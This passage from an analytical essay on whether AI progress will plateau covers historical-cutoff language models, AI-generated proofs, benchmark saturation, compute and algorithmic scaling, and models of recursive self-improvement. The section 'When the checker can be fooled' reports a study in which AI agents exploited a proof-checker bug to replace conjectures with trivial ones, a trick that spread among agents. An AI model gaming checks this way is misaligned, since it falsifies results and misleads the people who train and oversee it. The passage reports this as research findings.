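These failures would be stronger evidence if the models were more capable. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several historical models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. GPT-1900, trained on text from before 1900, scored 23.9 per cent. Their own TypewriterLM, with a cutoff of 1913, scored 27.9 per cent, while a modern model with little more than half as many parameters scored 51.6 per cent. Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, but a model that performs near chance on school science was unlikely to discover relativity.

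The shortage of old text makes better models hard to build. TypewriterLM's training data came to 54 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of what Llama 3 used. Scientific papers made up 0.13 per cent of the tokens, and all the text was in English, whereas Einstein published his early papers on relativity in German. Scanning errors make the shortage worse. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

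Their own model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. It produced one small positive result. After seeing a few examples of Python, a programming language invented some sixty years after its cutoff, it could write programs that were one line long or made small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Talkie also had some knowledge of the Second World War, because material from after 1930 had slipped into its training data. If a historical model did arrive at relativity, people would suspect that the theory had been in its training data.

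*The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, turns the idea into a formal procedure in which developers would submit their system's design before an expert committee picks the breakthrough the system must rediscover. That would stop developers from tailoring the system to the answer, but the committee would still need a large, clean set of historical data.

Two other experiments avoid that problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival theories, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of moving bodies, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when the names were visible, but only 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised the names and kept the statistics. It seemed to be recalling the history of science rather than judging the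 theories. The test had only five episodes, two of them invented, and the model was much smaller than the best ones.

In the second experiment, the model could have found the law in its data. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at MIT trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. According to 张, the model produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. This is good evidence that a model can learn from physical data without finding the simple principle behind it. It does not show that AI systems never find such principles. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the study's lead author, Keyon Vafa, says the team asked only whether models had done so yet.

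### What the 2026 proofs establish

Mathematics offers stronger evidence, because the systems involved are the best available and nobody knew the answers beforehand.

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro refuted this in 2026. The model constructed sets of points with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is roughly 10⁻³⁸. Even an ε this small refutes the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed excess. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the exponent to about 1.014. The AI's construction drew on existing results in algebraic number theory. 张 reports that Mullainathan called the construction a real conceptual advance that introduced some small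 new abstractions while combining ideas already in the literature.

Later results went further. In October OpenAI released 372 at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems where finding the best solution takes too long, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in the field. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, at first found much of OpenAI's proof unclear and thought it read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs, but this one came with a certificate that Lean, a program for checking proofs, could verify.

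Two more results came in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs within hours of each other of another central conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which says that a quantity called the permanent takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the similar-looking determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that mathematicians had regarded this conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. The two proofs establish different lower bounds on the number of operations.

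The 2026 proofs show that human ability does not limit what AI can prove. They are also strong evidence against the idea that language models can only rearrange what they have read, unless rearranging includes finding constructions that specialists had sought for decades without success. The abstraction barrier is harder to test because it concerns fundamental concepts. People had already defined prime numbers, permanents and determinants and posed the questions, and answering those questions is different from recognizing that a new definition is needed.

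People could use that distinction to avoid ever conceding the point, since almost any new idea looks like a combination of older ones in retrospect. Calculus, for example, grew out of earlier work on areas and tangents. A better test is whether mathematicians use the new constructions on other problems, as they do with important human ideas. This test will take time, because mathematicians have to understand the constructions first.

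The proofs are not evidence that AI can overcome the physical half of the barrier. A mathematician can work from agreed premises and settle a question with a valid proof, but a physicist also has to decide what to measure, which discrepancies matter and which quantities to use to describe the world. None of the proofs required an AI system to make those decisions. Genewein and colleagues add that new physical concepts have to be tested against reality, which can happen only as fast as experiments can be run. If so, the barrier might limit AI to the pace of experimental science for some kinds of discovery, but that would slow progress rather than stop it at human level.

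### The evaluation problem

Mathematics also has unusually good feedback. Fast, reliable feedback on general ability is difficult to produce once systems exceed the people who would judge them. This is the evaluation problem. Researchers need that feedback both to improve a system through training and to find out whether it has improved.

Benchmarks become less informative as models get better. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, the gain in capability that raises a score from 50 to 67 per cent raises a score of 98 per cent only to 99. On a test with 200 questions, chance alone moves a score of 98 per cent by about one point, so the test could not reliably detect that gain. If 2 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 98 per cent. Genewein and colleagues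 cite Akhtar and colleagues (2026) for the observation that benchmarks are saturating faster and faster. Harder questions help for a while, but people have to write them and know the answers.

Many kinds of work can't be checked quickly by a program. Suppose training a skill takes 100,000 graded attempts. If a program needs a minute to grade each one, a thousand computers can grade them all in under two hours. If an expert needs an hour for each, grading them takes more than 50 years of full-time work. Legal strategy, management and choosing research questions are closer to the second case, and it may take years to learn how good the work really was. AI will therefore probably improve more slowly at these kinds of work than at mathematics and programming. METR's November tests, in which models did better at coding than at designing evaluations, fit this pattern.

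Human judgement can still take a system some way past human performance, because recognising good work is often easier than producing it. Readers can tell which of two novels is better without being able to write either. Training on such comparisons can improve a system until people can no longer tell which of its outputs is better, and by then its work may be well above the level of anyone's own. After that point, training rewards whatever looks better to people, whether or not it is.

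Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to continue. The first is to automate the tests, for example by having one system set problems for another, or by having systems compete directly so that the standard rises as they improve. But a system might excel in such contests without being generally intelligent. The second is to measure open-ended achievement, such as scientific progress. Systems without broad ability would find it much harder to do well on this measure, but successes are rare and slow to confirm, so a system learns little from each one. Genewein and colleagues consider the design of a practical test of general superhuman ability an unsolved problem, and they think there is a serious possibility that poor evaluation will slow progress.

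### When the checker can be fooled

Automated checks can also fail in the domains that seem best suited to them. In a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), summarised by Genewein and colleagues, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. When the problems became too difficult, one agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. The method spread to other agents, which used it on problems they had not solved.

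If a developer had trained the next model on those results, its measured success would have risen while its mathematical ability stayed the same or fell. The same weakness does not cast doubt on a published proof whose statement people have compared with the original problem. Checking a statement is far easier than checking millions of lines of argument. But training involves too many attempts for people to inspect each one.

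Some of the agents pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, although nobody had assigned them that role. Paglieri and colleagues concluded that the group could have contained the cheating if these agents had been able to penalise it or call in the experimenters. AI systems might therefore help to supervise work that people cannot follow. Genewein and colleagues warn that such supervisors would need protection against collusion and against persuasion by the agents they were watching.

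## Whether compute, money and harder research bring a plateau

Better data and feedback help only developers that can afford the computers to use them. AI has improved because developers have bought more computing power, used better chips and found better algorithms. If one of these gains stopped, progress would slow, and it would slow more if that gain had been contributing more.

### What drives effective compute

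Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms improve enough that developers need only about a third as much computing power to reach the same performance. These gains multiply, so effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which they round down to 10 to be cautious. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

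If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take 18 months instead of 11. The slowdown would take several years to set in, because a level budget still buys chips. After spending has grown 2.5-fold a year for a long period, the latest year's purchases make up 60 per cent of everything bought so far. Repeating those purchases each year would add 60 per cent to the total in the first year, 38 per cent in the second and 27 per cent in the third, provided the old chips kept working.

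Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fall by a cautious factor of four each year, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

The algorithm factor is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies Epoch AI's index, estimated gains of about sixfold a year, faster than earlier studies had found. An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggests slower gains. They took a published training method and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply,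 the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

This probably understates progress at the leading companies, which train far larger models and have unpublished methods. Some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

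With spending flat and chips still improving, effective compute would grow 2.9-fold a year if algorithms improved at the rate in Patel and Han's experiment, and ninefold at the rate Ho and colleagues found. Ninefold is almost as fast as the tenfold growth that Genewein and colleagues expect with rising spending. But these estimates multiply growth factors that aren't independent. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and algorithms that help mainly at large scale are less useful if training runs stop growing. Davidson expects this second effect to be small, given how companies probably measure algorithmic progress. Even so, a long freeze in spending would probably slow algorithmic progress.

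### Why progress would slow before it stopped

Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text shrink in a regular way as they train it with more computing power. Such a regularity is a scaling law, and it usually takes the form of a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−b).

Here C is the computing power used in training, and L is the model's average error on text it has not seen. L∞ is the error that would remain however much computing power a developer used, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find the constants a and b by fitting the curve to real training runs.

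Only the error above L∞ can shrink. Suppose this removable error starts at 1 and b is 0.05. Cutting it to 0.9 takes about eight times as much effective compute, because (1/0.9)^(1/0.05) is roughly 8. Each further cut of 0.1 takes a larger multiple. The table shows how long each cut takes if effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, and if it grows only 4.5-fold because spending is flat.

| Cut in removable error | Increase in effective compute | Time with growing spending | Time with flat spending |
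|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.9 | 8-fold | 10 months | 17 months |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 11-fold | 12 months | 19 months |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 14-fold | 13 months | 21 months |
| 0.7 to 0.6 | 22-fold | 15 months | 25 months |

Progress slows in both cases but does not stop, because a power law has no point beyond which more computing power is useless. This gradual slowing depends on effective compute multiplying every year. If it instead grew each year by a fixed amount, equal to the starting amount, the first cut would take seven years and the second 78, which would in practice be a plateau.

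The effect on capability is less certain. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, which corresponds to a 7.6-fold annual increase in time horizon. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, flat spending would reduce the gain to about 0.34 units a year, and time horizons would grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a one-day horizon would still become a twelve-day horizon in two years.

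### Money, energy and chips

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year from its current annual rate of almost $40 billion, it would reach about $2.5 trillion in three years, around a twelfth of current US GDP. Growth this fast cannot last long, though spending could stay high afterwards.

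How long the expansion lasts depends partly on what AI earns. By autumn 2026, some of the large technology companies building data centres had negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. To keep expanding, they have to use savings or raise money from lenders and investors. Shares tied to AI also fell sharply that autumn, though this isn't evidence that models have stopped improving. Existing data centres keep running when share prices fall, but new ones can become harder to finance. Genewein and colleagues think cost could become a major bottleneck if progress depends entirely on scale, but might matter little if progress comes mainly from new algorithms.

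Electricity may be harder to expand than budgets. Suppose computing power per watt improves 1.5-fold a year, as fast as computing power per dollar. If total computing power grows 3.75-fold a year, electricity use has to grow 2.5-fold a year. A developer that used one gigawatt today would need about 98 gigawatts in five years, roughly the output of 98 large nuclear reactors. Power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build.

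Even when developers can get enough chips, the chips may spend much of their time waiting for data. If a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, a chip has to read all 100 gigabytes to produce one token. At four terabytes a second, that takes 25 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.2 milliseconds on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so faster arithmetic would save almost no time. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. In large training runs, thousands of chips also have to exchange results. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data could take most of the time as models grow, unless engineers develop better hardware. Growth in operations per dollar may therefore overstate growth in useful computing power.

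Shortages of electricity, chips and memory bandwidth are more likely to cause a slowdown or a stall than a plateau, because companies can build more power stations and factories and design better chips.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

Before the latest data came out, larger runs of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, seemed to have stopped bringing worthwhile gains. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that the era of scaling up pretraining had ended and that developers had turned to reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI had scaled up pretraining tenfold once more, for GPT-4.5, and then quietly retired the model.

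In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The error on "chocolate" is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word after the first three. Averaging this error over every token in a text gives the loss.

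On OpenAI's own code, the loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 40 to 47 per cent. This gain compounds with each token, so GPT-6.2 Astra would give the correct version of a typical 100-token passage a probability about 1.6 million times higher than GPT-4o would.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster since. Raschka concludes that pretraining has not plateaued, but would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

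Two weeks later Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's equivalent data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, gives the figures. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. The loss then fell to 0.250 in April 2026, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The flat stretch was therefore at most a stall, although anyone who looked only at this measure at the time could have taken it for a plateau.

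Capability kept rising even then, because another way of improving models more than made up for the one that had stopped working for a while. The same three Sonnet models scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's models followed the same pattern. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149, largely because of RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers began to focus on RL.

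RL has diminishing returns too. Suppose a model's test score rises from 20 to 80 per cent when it uses 100 times as much computing power on each problem. If each tenfold increase in computing power for RL raises the score by only half as much as a tenfold increase per problem, the same gain would take 10,000 times as much RL. Developers can also combine RL with more computing power per problem. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some recent models keep improving when they spend far more computing power on a problem than they ever did in training. This gives developers another way to improve results when training gets too expensive, though they have to pay for it again on every task.

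Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders usually estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. At fourfold growth a year, the largest runs would have passed 10²⁷ by 2026, so these Claude models achieved much more than GPT-4 with at most a tenth of the computing power the trend implied. However, Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

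Calculations of effective compute suggest a smaller role for algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year while computing power grows 3.75-fold, they account for 45 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If they improve sixfold, they account for 58 per cent. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share of overall AI progress at perhaps 60 to 80 per cent. Anthropic's figures suggest that computing power per training run has grown much more slowly than total computing power, which would make Kaplan's account plausible.

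Compute remains important even though algorithms outweigh it in training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, testing ideas and generating training data. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but thinks a developer might stay among the leaders without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run. On this view, a shortage of compute would hold AI back mainly by limiting experiments.

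Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal for pacing AI development, in which companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss useful as an early warning but a poor basis for a limit. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, before it stopped the more capable o3. Companies could make their loss look worse without harming their products. They might also rely more heavily on RL, in which badly designed rewards can teach models to misbehave. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan would also track capability after training, whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

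Forecasters, like regulators, have no single input or measure that reliably tracks capability. Capability can rise while loss stays flat. Loss can also start falling much faster without a matching speedup in capability, as METR observed of OpenAI's models in 2026.

### When ideas get harder to find

New algorithms come from research, and research tends to get harder as a field matures. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this by treating progress as the product of two quantities:

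growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, then divides each field's growth rate by that number to get its research productivity. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is a useful example because the growth rate stayed nearly constant for decades. Sustaining that rate eventually took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the growth per researcher fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving roughly every ten years.

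If AI research follows this pattern, developers will need ever more researchers to keep algorithms improving at the same rate, and they might need them much sooner than chip makers did. The 18-fold increase accompanied about 21 doublings in the number of transistors. Algorithms that improve threefold a year go through 21 doublings in about 13 years. If each doubling made AI research as much harder as it did chip research, AI developers would need 18 times as many researchers by then.

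Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. A company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI system within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, then after about 15 months running 18 times as many copies would cost the same as running the original number did. With 4.5-fold growth a year, this would take 23 months, still far less than 13 years.

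The reply assumes that AI systems can already do the work of human researchers. Until they can, developers have to recruit people or give them better tools. The reply also covers only the thinking part of research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. In this model, multiplying the researchers by 18 without adding computing power would make progress only about 4.9 times as fast (18^0.55). The extra copies would generate more ideas but would have to wait for computing power to test them.

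Even a 4.9-fold increase would outweigh many years of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. Harder research is therefore a stronger reason to expect a slowdown before AGI than after it. Whether AI researchers could also make progress accelerate depends on how much each improvement helps them find the next one.

### What current methods may lack

More computing power and more researchers would not be enough if current methods lacked something that AGI needs. Scaling laws describe average prediction error and do not guarantee that any particular skill will improve. A skill that AGI needs could fail to improve while everything else got better, and this could stop progress towards AGI much more abruptly than diminishing returns would.

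Continual learning is the best-known candidate. Developers usually train a model and then freeze its parameters. During a task, the model can use what is in its working memory, but it does not permanently learn from the experience. A person who spends six months in a job learns which colleagues to ask and which shortcuts cause trouble. A model can keep written notes, but it has to find and reread them each time, and much practical skill is hard to write down. If the parameters are allowed to change during use, new learning can overwrite old knowledge.

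Longer working memory would help, but it takes a lot of compute. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares every token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. Newer designs avoid this by compressing earlier text into a summary of fixed size, but they risk losing details that turn out to matter.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a problem with learning to act from records of other people's actions. Suppose a model learns from doctors' notes that leave out some test results. In the notes, an antibiotic prescription is good evidence that the doctor had seen a positive test. If the model later prescribes antibiotics, it may treat its own decision as evidence that the patient has an infection. More records of the same kind would not correct this mistake. The model would have to act and observe the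 consequences, which RL allows.

Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are not enough for AGI, but they think developers may be able to extend these methods without replacing them. Models have already improved on many of their known weaknesses as developers added RL, external memory and tools. If AGI instead required a completely different kind of learning, nobody could predict when someone would discover it, and progress could stall for years.

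Researchers could test this by giving successive generations of models a long job that depends on information absent from their training, such as maintaining one company's software for six months. They could compare how much the models and newly hired people improved between the first month and the last, both with and without written notes. If each generation started the job better but improved no more during it than the previous one, scaling would be raising the models' initial skill without giving them the ability to learn from experience. If each generation came closer to improving as much as people did, current methods would look able to solve continual learning.

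## Whether AI research done by AI keeps progress going

Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement they make may help them make the next one. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It could make progress accelerate even if developers added no staff or chips, but it could also weaken with every round because later improvements are harder to find.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design better machines than people can. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". According to Genewein and colleagues, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff was the first to discuss hyperbolic growth from AI self-improvement, in 1985.

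Good's conclusion does not follow from automation alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if AI systems did all the research, each improvement might still take longer than the last. The paper uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in staff or computing power.

Weak versions of the loop already exist. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* A saving that small hardly speeds up the search for the next one. For progress to accelerate, each gain would have to speed up later research much more.

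### A model of the loop

A simple model shows how strong the feedback has to be. Let R be all the research done so far, and let S be software quality, measured by how much AI research a fixed set of computers can do. Suppose a power law connects them:

S = R^r.

The exponent r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research doubles. Doubling the research makes software 2.3 times as good if r is 1.2, but only 1.6 times as good if r is 0.7.

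Now suppose AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays the same. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research each month, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

dR/dt = k · S,

where k is a constant. Together, the two equations give the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate of S = r · k · S^(1 − 1/r).

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and software grows exponentially at a steady rate. If r is below 1, growth slows. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

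| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 89% | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 135% | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |

When r is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only about 55 months, however many doublings there are. In the equations, software becomes infinitely good by then. Real software can't, so something the model leaves out would have to slow the loop first. For example, if the best possible software were 1,000 times as good as today's, progress would have to stop after about ten doublings.

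When r is below 1, progress slows but never reaches a ceiling. If r is 0.7, for example, software quality grows in the long run in proportion to time raised to the power 2.33, so running the loop for ten times as long makes software about 215 times as good. A fixed team of human researchers with the same r would make it only five times as good, because their research would accumulate at a constant rate. Automation could therefore still make progress much faster than it would have been without AI, even with r below 1.

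The model also assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but in practice they duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by writing progress as S^φ · (research effort)^λ, where S is software quality. A λ below 1 means doubling research effort less than doubles progress, and a φ below 1 means progress doesn't keep pace with software quality unless research effort grows. In this version r equals λ/(1 − φ), and growth still accelerates only if r is above 1.

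Duplication can make the acceleration much gentler. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last, and the mathematical limit moves from 55 months to about 90. So forecasters who agree on r can still disagree about how fast an intelligence explosion would be.

### What r might be

Fully automated research doesn't exist yet, so economists estimate r from research done mostly by people. If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort.

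Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic progress both grow threefold a year, which gives an r of 1, the threshold value. But they also list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold a year, for all stages of training together. If research effort still triples each year, these estimates imply an r between 0.37 and 2.1. The data could therefore support either a marked slowdown or a rapid acceleration.

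Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which presents a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is more optimistic about the feedback loop. It argues from past returns to software research that the loop could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the whole process. A later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, notes that both papers rely heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence. Whitfill and Wu consider the evidence that r exceeds 1 imperfect and say it varies between areas of research.

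The simple model also describes a future in which AI does all the research. To test whether today's partly automated research already sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two more quantities: how much software improvements raise AI capability, and how much capability gains raise research effort. The product must exceed 1 for the research to sustain itself.

Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, AI progress can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which requires a rise of about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reported gains in engineers' productivity that each point has added around 9 per cent to research effort since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half. They conclude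 that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the feedback is getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The same calculation puts the loop just below the threshold if they improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and already above it if they improve tenfold. The 9 per cent figure is also uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain from its Claude Mythos Preview model.

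### Feedback through chips and money

AI could also improve the hardware that the simple model holds fixed. It might design better chips, help run the factories that make them, and earn money to buy more. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective estimates of the chance that each kind of improvement could sustain acceleration: about 50 per cent for better software alone, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips.

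Several weak feedback loops can together make growth accelerate even if none could do so alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.6 per cent. Software's percentage growth would slow, because progress must rise by a full 1 per cent to keep it steady. Suppose the same is true of chips. If a 1 per cent improvement in either also raises progress in the other by 0.5 per cent, then improving both by 1 per cent raises progress in each by 1.1 per cent, and growth in both accelerates.

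Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition of this kind. They treat the economy as a network of research fields and add a loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to research. Mathematically, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix containing the strengths of all the links between fields must exceed 1. In the example with software and chips, it is 1.1.

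In a simulation that researchers fitted to recent trends in AI progress, growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. This requires AI to do all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other fields. The researchers also find that bottlenecks don't change the outcome if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

The simulation starts from fully automated software research, so it doesn't predict when that will happen. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. A new algorithm can be in use within days, but a chip factory takes years to build.

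### Whether experiments hold the loop back

Researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of computing power. If better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same hardware, each one has less computing power for experiments. The effect on progress depends on how far careful thinking can replace experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Labour and computing power can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, and each needs the other if σ is below 1. For example, suppose the two start out equally important, and a company then runs 1,000 times as many AI researchers with the same computing power for experiments. Research effort would rise about 330-fold if σ is 2.58 and about 32-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, research effort could at most double, however many AI researchers the company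 added.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, better software can cause explosive growth only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which they find implausible. A σ below 1 would therefore all but rule out an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

They tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff in those years. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power can replace labour. The calculation gave a σ of 2.58, well above the level at which computing power would be a bottleneck.

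Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, assuming that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each operation became cheaper. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

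The same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of their training computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If the true ratio has changed over time, the second estimate of σ could be badly wrong.

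The dispute is about how large experiments need to be. Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck argument by arguing that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster on the same hardware. This holds if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if they always have to test ideas on something close to the latest model, because experiments then have to grow as developers use better algorithms to train better models.

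AI researchers might reduce the problem by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. A reliable test at a thousandth of the scale lets a company run 1,000 experiments in place of one. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests that experiments near the size of the best models need not grow as fast as a company's total computing power. This is some evidence against a severe bottleneck, but it comes from one company.

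### Tasks that only people can do

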